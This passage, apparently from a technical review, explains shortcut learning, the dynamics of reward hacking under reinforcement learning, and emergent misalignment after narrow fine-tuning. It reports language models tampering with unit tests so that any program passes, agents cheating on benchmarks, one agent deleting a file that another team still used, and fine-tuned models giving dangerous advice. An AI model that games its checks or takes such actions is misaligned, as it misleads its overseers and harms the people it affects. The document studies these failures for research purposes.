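Once the network has learned the shortcut, 29% of the loss remains, and the push towards the rule is about a fifth as strong as before. Half of that push comes from the 50 exceptions. The shortcut has stopped growing because strengthening it further would help in 950 cases exactly as much as it would hurt in the other 50. If the rule then adds one point to the correct label's score in every case, strengthening the shortcut would do more harm than good, and gradient descent starts to shrink it. An imperfect shortcut can therefore lose even without weight decay.

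Memorising the exceptions removes most of this pressure, and this probably happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Their networks got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training cases right, more than a feature with 95% predictivity can explain, but only about 95% of new cases. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows the process in a small example. In one version, the network learned the shortcut first and later moved to the core feature. In another, it memorised the exceptions using details specific to each example, so there was no pressure left to learn the core feature.

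### Coloured borders and weight decay

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) added a shortcut to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each class a border colour and varied how often the border matched the label. They then tested a small image network on "clean" pictures, which had no borders.

| Share of borders that match the label | Accuracy on clean pictures | Shortcut reliance |
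|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 10.2% | 1.0 |

With ten classes, 10.2% is about what guessing would give. A perfect shortcut has no exceptions, so using the border never makes the network misclassify a training picture. As the network becomes more confident, the gradient that would teach it to recognise the objects in the photographs shrinks towards zero. Recognising the objects would not improve the fit, so only weight decay could favour it, and only if it needed smaller weights than using the border.

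Truong and Truong propose that this is usually the case. In their account, a network first reaches a shortcut that needs large weights, and weight decay then slowly moves it towards real features that need smaller ones. The predicted delay is roughly

T ∝ (1/ηλ) × log(V_shortcut / V_real)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each V is the sum of squared weights a solution needs. Weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, intermediate decay should produce a delayed switch, and strong decay should prevent learning. The next table shows accuracy on clean pictures when 95% of the borders matched.

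| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

The two larger networks did best with intermediate decay, as predicted, although each was trained with only one seed. The small network, which the main experiments used, did best with weak decay. Its weight norm rose and fell at intermediate strengths as expected, but a falling norm doesn't show that one strategy replaced another. The clean test measures how well the network does without the border, so it isn't a conflict test. The reliance score of 0.7 suggests that the network still used the border when there was one.

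The theory's formal definition gives the shortcut the larger weight norm, but its argument for why networks reach the shortcut first gives it the smaller one. If using the border required larger weights, weight decay should eventually favour real features even when every border matched. That didn't happen in 200 passes through the data, so either the border needed smaller weights or training was too short. The proof shows how long the weights take to shrink, but not that they end up encoding real features.

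The prediction of a 1/λ delay also failed on CIFAR-10. On the bird photographs, accuracy on the hardest group stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. On celebrity faces, it fell slightly as decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to the norms of the two solutions not being cleanly separated. That may be right, but then the theory makes useful predictions in few realistic cases. The number of exceptions explains the fall from 78.2% to 10.2% more easily than weight norms do.

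### Training cases as players in a game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats training as a game whose players are the training cases. Each case contributes a gradient that mainly trains either a core part of the network or a shortcut part. A case's payoff is how much its own loss drops after an update. Over time, more cases train whichever part has brought the higher payoff, apart from rare random switches.

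Let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut parts have received, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly each kind of gradient affects the other part. If every case trains the core part, each receives a payoff of A. If every case trains the shortcut part, each receives B:

A = 1 + γw₂ − w₁

B = 1 − w₂ − γw₁

The two choices pay equally when the share of cases training the core part is

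x* = (B + γA) / [(1 + γ)A + (1 − γ)B]

The share of cases training the core part grows when it is above x* and shrinks when it is below. If every update uses all the training data, the shortcut takes over in the long run when x* is greater than one half. With w₁ = w₂ = 0 and γ = 0.5, x* is 0.75. When every case trains the core part, random switches by just over a quarter of the cases are enough to move the game towards the shortcut, while the reverse change needs switches by more than three quarters. If switches are rare, the game therefore spends nearly all its time with every case training the shortcut.

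At this point A and B are equal, so the shortcut's advantage comes entirely from an assumption about γ. The model assumes gradients for the shortcut also help the core part, while gradients for the core feature work against the shortcut part. If γ is zero, x* is exactly one half and neither side has an advantage.

Li, Gai and Zhang also prove that small random batches favour the core feature if there are enough cases and A is greater than B. By chance, some batches consist mostly of cases that train the core part, and these cases then get the higher payoff. They tested the difference on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. After full-batch training, the cases' gradients still separated by colour, but after training in batches of 128 they separated by digit category. Accuracy on ordinary test cases was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128, and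 smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a similar benefit from larger steps, which also make training noisier.

The model's strongest assumption is that the core and shortcut parts use separate neurons and that the connections between them have little lasting effect. To check this, the researchers froze a small trained network and fitted two new output layers, one for digits and one for colour, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit output used three and the colour output used a different one. This is weak evidence, because the penalty encourages such a result and the test covers only one layer. The assumption fails for the BERT networks that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, where the better strategy depended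 on the shortcut's attention heads.

### Shortcuts spread through the layers

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts in four kinds of image network. They divided each network into six blocks and built hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean pictures and the others from pictures with a shortcut. In one experiment, the shortcut was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of a photograph, and it raised ResNet-18's error on clean pictures from 4.3% to 25.3%.

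No single block caused all of the added error. Taking one block from a clean network and training the rest on the marked pictures removed at most 76% of that error. Taking one block from a shortcut network and training the rest on clean pictures produced at most 10% of it. Earlier blocks mainly encoded the shortcut, while later ones mainly stopped using the core features.

Tsoy and Konstantinov call this second effect forgetting. But for the most common shortcuts in each dataset, the final layer accounted for 67–88% of the effect, and that layer only weights the features it receives. Much of the apparent forgetting may therefore have occurred because the shortcut outweighed core features that were still present.

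### Speed, cost or fit

The speed account explains why shortcuts usually lead early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that the part of the output driven by shortcut features settles much faster than the part driven by core features. The account also explains why a perfect shortcut keeps its lead, and why an imperfect one can keep it once the network has memorised the exceptions. But a fast start isn't enough to keep a shortcut ahead if the network still gets the exceptions wrong, because those errors keep pushing it towards the rule.

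The efficiency account has less support here. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links reliance on a shortcut to the strength of regularisation, the shortcut's simplicity and its correlation with the core feature. But nobody has shown that weight decay generally favours the intended rule. Tsoy and Konstantinov also changed the training settings of individual blocks. Their measures of the shortcut's location helped predict the effect of changing the learning rate, but not of changing weight decay.

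The evidence account best explains why exceptions matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as choosing the solution with the lowest value of

description length of the solution + N × extra bits needed per training case

where N is the number of cases. In the worked example, the shortcut needs about 0.286 extra bits per case. If the rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 7,000 cases. For a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, this takes about 25,000 cases, and for a perfect one it never happens.

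Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with misleading colours and found that networks switched features in the order the formula predicts. But they estimated description length with prequential coding, which depends on how quickly a learner improves as it sees more data. A feature that is slow to learn therefore counts as complex, so the test can't fully separate the evidence account from the speed account.

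The formula also implies that more data can eventually favour a shortcut over the intended rule. Every picture also carried a small watermark that revealed which group of training data it came from. Combining the watermark with the other features predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape alone, but requires memorising many patterns. The better predictions outweigh this extra complexity only when there is enough data, and the network then becomes less reliable on pictures from a new source.

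## Solving the task or gaming the test under reinforcement learning

A shortcut in supervised learning survives because it fits examples that someone else chose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples by attempting a task, and an automatic check assigns each attempt a reward. If the task is to write a program, the check may be a set of tests. The model can pass them by solving the problem or by exploiting a weakness in the tests, which is called reward hacking.

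Reinforcement learning can only reinforce strategies that the model tries, whereas supervised training supplies the right answers. Whether a model learns to game the test therefore depends on both how often it tries to and how much reward it gets when it does.

### How a better-paid strategy spreads

Suppose a model has two strategies, A and B, and A earns more reward by an amount Δ. Each strategy has a score, θ_A or θ_B, and the model uses A with probability

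p = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

This is a softmax policy. If B earns r, the average reward is r + pΔ. Exact policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on this average, without the noise that comes from sampling attempts. Raising θ_A changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising θ_B changes it at the opposite rate, so

dθ_A/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

dθ_B/dt = −p(1 − p)Δ

The gap between the scores grows at 2p(1 − p)Δ. Each unit of growth in the gap raises p by p(1 − p), which gives

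dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, is a useful comparison. In it, a type's share grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the population average. Strategy A exceeds the average by (1 − p)Δ, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

A learner would follow the replicator equation if it raised each strategy's score at a rate equal to the strategy's reward, regardless of how often it used the strategy. Under policy gradient, a rare strategy's score barely moves, and each movement adds little to the strategy's probability p. When p is small, halving it halves the growth rate in the replicator equation but quarters it under policy gradient.

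Integrating from a starting share p₀ gives the time until A reaches one half:

policy gradient: T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / 2Δ

replicator: T = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / Δ

With p₀ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.5, policy gradient takes about 1,013 time units (1,000 − 1 + 14), while the replicator equation takes about 14 (6.9/0.5).

| Starting share of the better-paid strategy | Policy gradient | Replicator |
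|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 4 |
| 1% | 108 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 18 |

Making a strategy ten times rarer adds about five time units to its rise under the replicator equation, but makes the rise take eight to ten times as long under policy gradient. A rare strategy, whether a hack or a correct method, can therefore stay unused for a whole training run even if it earns much more reward. The rise also looks sudden, because under policy gradient a strategy that starts at 0.1% spends about 905 of its 1,013 time units below 1%. A low rate of hacking partway through training is therefore weak evidence that hacking will stay rare.

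For comparison, a supervised network trained on strategy A's answers from the start would need about four units, because supervised training pushes hardest when the right answer is unlikely.

Practical algorithms change these times. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same problem and divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If each strategy always earns the same reward and the groups are very large, the equation becomes dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^1.5, and the climb from 0.1% takes about 32 units. But a group without the rare strategy provides no signal about it, and with 16 attempts per group and a share of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain it.

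### Hacking that fails, fades and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more if it passed every test. The researchers also let the models change the tests, but never suggested doing so.

In roughly the first ten training steps, the models tampered with the tests in many of their attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the altered tests still included checks that the model's own program could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to tampering, now in a way that let any program pass, and this strategy soon became dominant. Both models went through these phases with all five seeds.

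Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a lack of reward from honest solving. A hack that always works earns a reward of 3.5. If honest programs always compile and 15% of them pass, they earn 0.95 on average, 2.55 less than the hack. If 60% pass, they earn 2.3 on average, 1.2 less than the hack.

The researchers tested the explanation in two ways. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to it. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. In both models, hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. The second test is better because it weakened the reinforcement of honest solving without making the problems harder.

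Neither test explains where the more effective hack came from. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve problems taught the models what a passing output looks like. The policy-gradient equation allows a simpler explanation: the effective hack was rare at first but spread from the beginning because it worked, while the more common hack failed and died out. Deciding between these explanations would require tracking each kind of hack separately, starting at the first training step.

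By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of these problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Phi-4-mini still solved 57.3%, compared with 68.2% for the copy trained without access. It had therefore kept much of its programming ability, even though training had almost stopped it from solving the kind of problem it trained on.

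Hacking became less frequent, but did not stop, when training reduced the reward for attempts that strongly showed a pattern of internal activity associated with taking shortcuts. The better of two versions of this method cut hacking to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and 15.1% in Llama.

### Why hacking can grow when it pays no more than solving

In that experiment, hacking won because it earned more reward on average. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that hacking can also win when a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward. The paper's verifier, an automatic check that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which count as hacks.

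In the simplest case there is one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own score. Let G, H and N be their probabilities. Under exact policy gradient,

d/dt log(H/G) = N(H − G)

While the verifier still rejects some attempts, the more common of the two accepted answers gains on the other. Suppose the hack starts at 40% of attempts, with the correct answer and the rejected one at 30% each, so that the hack makes up 57% of accepted answers at first. By the time the verifier accepts 99.8% of attempts, the hack makes up 81% of accepted answers. Training has raised the reward almost to its maximum, but correct answers have fallen from 30% of all attempts to about 19%.

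In a real network, answers share weights, so reinforcing one changes the others. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Let p be the share of answers accepted and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Hacks gain on correct answers if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage and the second hack bias. Leakage is positive if moving from rejected answers towards correct ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common.

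For example, if most rejected answers are long solutions with a slip near the end, they resemble correct answers more than they resemble hacks. Training that makes them less likely also holds back correct answers, so hacks gain. If most rejected answers are failed hacks, the same process holds back hacks instead.

This is why two models with the same starting shares can end up differently. In one set of simulations by Moya and colleagues, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of answers, and 30% of those were hacks. The researchers changed only the features of the rejected answers.

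| Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Sum | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises for longer, then falls |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Keeps rising |

Leakage could also explain the rebound in Wu and Tang's models, though nobody has measured it there. Early on, many of the low-reward attempts were failed hacks, so training away from them would discourage hacking in general. Once the models had switched to solving the task honestly, most low-reward attempts were failed honest attempts, and training away from those would favour hacking.

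The mathematics assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never changes, and the condition holds only for the current weights. To test whether the effect survives ordinary training, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. Hacks already outnumbered correct answers before training, 39.1% to 30.5%, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rarer hack would have won.

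The training record cannot reveal this kind of failure, because if two accepted answers earn the same reward, training proceeds identically whichever one is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that, as a result, no monitor can reliably detect hacks from the verifier's feedback alone. Extra information can help a lot. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, the model ended up 95.2% correct.

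### One output style takes over

Reinforcement learning also selects among strategies that solve the task without gaming the test. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on mathematical text that included sets of worked problems in recognisable styles. Two sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contained solutions written as code in different formats, and a third used ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school-level word problems. The models came to write almost all their solutions in a single style, usually within one pass through the problems.

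The style that won was usually the one that was most accurate at the start, even if it was not the most common. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but switched to TinyGSM. This fits the policy-gradient equation, since the TinyGSM style earned more reward and, at 28%, was already common enough to spread.

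Two other cases do not fit an equation with fixed rewards. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of styles, and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 style became dominant and overall accuracy fell. A model with a billion parameters, trained on all three sets, switched to ordinary language, even though at the start that style was its least common and was less accurate than TinyGSM.

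A likely reason is that accuracy within each style also changes during training. A style that improves quickly with practice can go from earning less reward than the other style to earning more before the other has taken over. This resembles the gated mixture in the speed account, where the circuit that improves faster gets more of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at answering in ordinary language, but they didn't measure how fast each style could improve.

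During the takeover, one of the small models became more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but by the end of training it was slightly less likely to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. Some of the abandoned solutions had evidently been useful. A stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model preserved some solutions in ordinary language and left single-attempt accuracy about the same.

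The shift towards one style was only mild under expert iteration, in which a model generates solutions and then trains on the correct ones. The researchers think this is probably because they restarted each round from the original pretrained model. If so, a style takes over largely because each gain makes the next one easier.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

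| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than interference with a scoring program. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

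These rates show that frequent cheating is avoidable but not what prevents it, because the models differ in pretraining, rewards and safety training. An average rate can also hide large differences between situations. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, placed several kinds of loophole in text games and tested 12 models. One, GLM-5.1, read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials but altered them in only 5.7%.

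Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more as the games became harder. This matches Wu and Tang's finding that models tend to hack when honest solutions rarely earn reward, although here the models' weights did not change. In a series of word games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

Low reported rates of cheating may also be underestimates, because cheating is easy to miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

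### When both strategies earn full reward

Once every attempt earns full reward, Δ is zero and the reward no longer pushes the model toward either strategy. A hack and a solution receive the same reward, as do two policies that behave identically for different motives. The outcome then depends on earlier training, before the reward reached its maximum, and on any other training pressures.

The speed account explains the earlier period, when the model was still making mistakes. In the three-answer example, the more common strategy gained most during this period. A hack that is easy to find and quick to perfect can build a lead then, and the reward will not reverse it later.

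A penalty for departing from the starting model adds a pressure of its own. If β is the strength of the usual penalty, called a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

final odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(Δ/β)

With a starting share of 0.1%, Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 148 and A ends at 13%. With Δ = 0, the odds stay the same as after pretraining. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so it is similar to the evidence account. The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, which a training run may not reach.

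Without such a penalty, the evidence account predicts that the simpler of two equally rewarded strategies should win. More training on the same tasks would not change that outcome. Adding tasks on which the hack fails would change it, just as exceptions weaken a shortcut, but only if the check catches the failure.

Weight decay continues after the reward has stopped changing the weights, and under the efficiency account it could favour either hacking or solving the task. A hack that works on every problem may need less circuitry than a general solution, but the model may already have learned most of the general solution in pretraining. None of these experiments measured the weights that hacking and solving require.

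The interaction account is the most useful addition, because leakage is a form of interaction. Whether hacks or solutions become more common depends partly on which share more weights with failed attempts. Changing the mix of failed attempts could therefore change which wins, even if hacks and solutions start equally common and earn the same reward.

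## Why fine-tuning produces general rather than narrow misbehaviour

Researchers have tested the efficiency account in a large language model by comparing the weights needed for two kinds of misbehaviour that fine-tuning can produce.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour beyond the training task emergent misalignment. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict it.

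Suppose the training data consist only of wrong answers to medical questions. A model can fit them with a general solution, "misbehave everywhere", or a narrow one, "misbehave only on medical questions". Any question outside medicine is a conflict test, because the two solutions lead to different answers.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) obtained both the general and narrow solutions and compared them in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

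Mixing in good advice on other topics did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model also rarely gave bad medical advice (less than 5% of the time).

The researchers therefore penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine:

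loss = error on the bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other topics

KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next token differ from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical. The texts on other topics were close copies of the medical examples, adapted to subjects such as finance, and included both good and bad answers. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

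With a smaller β, some models also seemed narrowly misaligned, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general solution in a suppressed form, so the researchers excluded them from the comparison.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three adapters, small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the residual stream. The other two were LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. One had rank 1, the smallest possible, and the other had rank 32. All three acted on layer 24.

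### Smaller weights and more tolerance for noise

Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency by multiplying each trained adapter by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical data at each size. Compared with the general solution, the narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

To measure stability, they replaced an adapter's weights x with

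x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new weights are 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's, for all three adapters. The researchers also removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters went back to the general solution.

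The return to the general solution is more informative than the difference in loss. The narrow models had trained on an extra objective, so a somewhat higher medical loss is unsurprising. Removing the penalty was bound to move their weights, but they returned to the general solution when they could have moved to a better narrow solution nearby.

These results only partly support the efficiency account. In the original theory, weight decay decides between circuits that fit equally well, but here the general solution also fits better, which could be enough for it to win. The general solution typically needed smaller weights yet changed the model's output about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions, which is closer to the original definition of efficiency.

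Weight decay is also an unlikely cause. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a small follow-up experiment, used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01. These settings shrink a weight by about 0.01% in 1,000 steps, and many fine-tuning runs are shorter than that. The size of the change more likely matters because an adapter starts with no effect on the network, so training reaches a solution sooner if it requires only a small change. This explanation is closer to the speed account.

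### What pretraining had already built

The size of the change depends on what the model already contains. Soligo and colleagues found that the direction for the general solution in the model's internal activity is more influential in the pretraining data than the direction for the narrow one. Pretraining may therefore have built a feature for general bad behaviour, which fine-tuning only has to strengthen. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* suggests that a model gains little from a separate feature for bad medical advice because sources unreliable only about medicine produce less text than sources unreliable about everything. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes such features as personas, types of character that a model learns from text.

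Two experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of shared persona directions that existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's activity during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. The experiment doesn't establish whether pretraining or later safety training created these directions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining of small models on artificial tasks. As that share grew, the rate of misbehaviour on other tasks after narrow fine-tuning on a hard task rose from about 20% to about 37% of the rate on the trained task.

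A single feature probably doesn't explain all misbehaviour, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions that fine-tuning on different datasets produced in Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%.

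*BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked a set of internal features responsible for broad misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but with longer training the misalignment returned through other directions in the same layer. The tendency towards general misbehaviour evidently doesn't depend on one particular feature.

### The cost of a gate that misfires

The general solution might also win because it has the lower loss. In an online discussion of the work, one of its authors suggested that a narrow solution needs a gate that detects whether a question is medical, and incurs a high loss whenever the gate misses a medical question. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, which penalises a confident mistake far more than mild uncertainty.

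In this invented example, the narrow solution's gate fails in 2% of cases. The narrow solution gives the training answer a probability of 95% when the gate works and 1% when the gate fails. The general solution always gives that answer a probability of 90%.

| Solution | Loss when the gate works | Loss when the gate fails | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.051 | 4.605 | 0.142 |
| General | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

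The narrow solution is better than the general one in 98% of cases but worse on average. It matches the general solution on average only if the gate fails in less than about 1.2% of cases.

A model that gives bad answers only to medical questions can have a higher training loss than one that gives them to all questions, even though language models recognise medical questions very well and could treat doubtful ones as medical. If the model is only 95% sure that a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental, it may give the bad answer a somewhat lower probability than a model that doesn't need to decide.

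*flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* tested the idea by making the gate easier to learn. It fine-tuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice, with either "medical query" or the nonsense phrase "flamingo burrito" as a label in the instructions before each conversation. The resulting models gave bad medical advice with or without the label. Without it, they answered non-medical questions almost as well as before fine-tuning, but with it they were as misaligned as an ordinary emergently misaligned model.

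This shows that an easy cue makes misbehaviour narrower, though each setting was run only once. The result fits both explanations, because an easier gate misfires less and is also simpler to build. The experiment's author still considers simplicity the main cause.

Losses on individual questions would help to distinguish the misfire explanation from the simplicity explanation. If misfires are the problem, most of the narrow solution's extra loss should come from a few borderline questions. A further test would be to remove those questions, retrain both solutions and then drop the penalty. The narrow model should stay narrow if misfires were the cause, but if it still became general, simplicity would be the better explanation.

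### Searching for a narrow solution by other routes

Ordinary training might reach a narrow solution by a different path. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by varying the learning rate during training. Their ICML workshop paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reports results for 29 learning-rate schedules, all with Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. On test sets of more than 200 questions, the largest advantage of any run over one with a higher loss was only 2 to 5 points out of 100.

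In most of the models and datasets Zhang and colleagues studied, lower training loss was associated with more misalignment. This is consistent with the general solution winning because it achieves lower loss, but they acknowledge that all the schedules may have led to the same region of weight space.

Even with the general solution, misbehaviour fades as questions get further from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the more a model's internal responses to a test question and to the training questions overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the centre of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. Some dependence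 on context therefore arises without training having to build a gate.

The general solution does not always come first. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the models that became misaligned after training on insecure code had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before broad misalignment reached statistical significance. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task. Learning speed alone doesn't easily explain the late misalignment on code, unless the general change began earlier and was too small to detect. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned on code with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

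### When harmless data help

When harmless examples are mixed into the training data, a model that misbehaves everywhere no longer has the lower loss, because it gets those examples wrong. Training then favours a model that misbehaves only in some contexts, even though it must also learn which contexts those are. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models do learn to limit their misbehaviour this way, but they can misbehave in more contexts than the training data require.

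In one experiment, the recipes used for fine-tuning contained poison only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat, and tested them with and without an instruction to answer in a code template.

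| Model and training mixture | Ordinary questions | With the code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models had learned a solution between the general and narrow ones. They misbehaved in many ways, but only where the context resembled the bad data. Code is unusually easy to tell apart from chat, which may be why the models learned to limit their misbehaviour this way with so little harmless data.

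The content of the harmless data matters as well as the amount. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that random harmless examples only partly prevented broad misalignment and made answers less coherent. Choosing examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does worked better. The loss explanation would predict this, because the general solution increases loss most on these examples. Soligo and colleagues had applied a KL penalty to other topics. When Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues applied one to the harmful training data itself, it stopped the narrow misbehaviour as well as the broad kind.

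*ContextLift* (2026) came closer to a truly narrow solution. With generic harmless data, misaligned answers fell to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but one sentence pointing to the training domain brought the rate back up to 58.2% for models trained on bad medical advice. Safety examples set in contexts taken from the training data largely prevented this increase, and the models still gave bad answers to at least 92.9% of new questions from the training domain. Ordinary training can therefore produce a narrow solution if the data include examples of where the misbehaviour should stop.

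### Misalignment rates depend on the test

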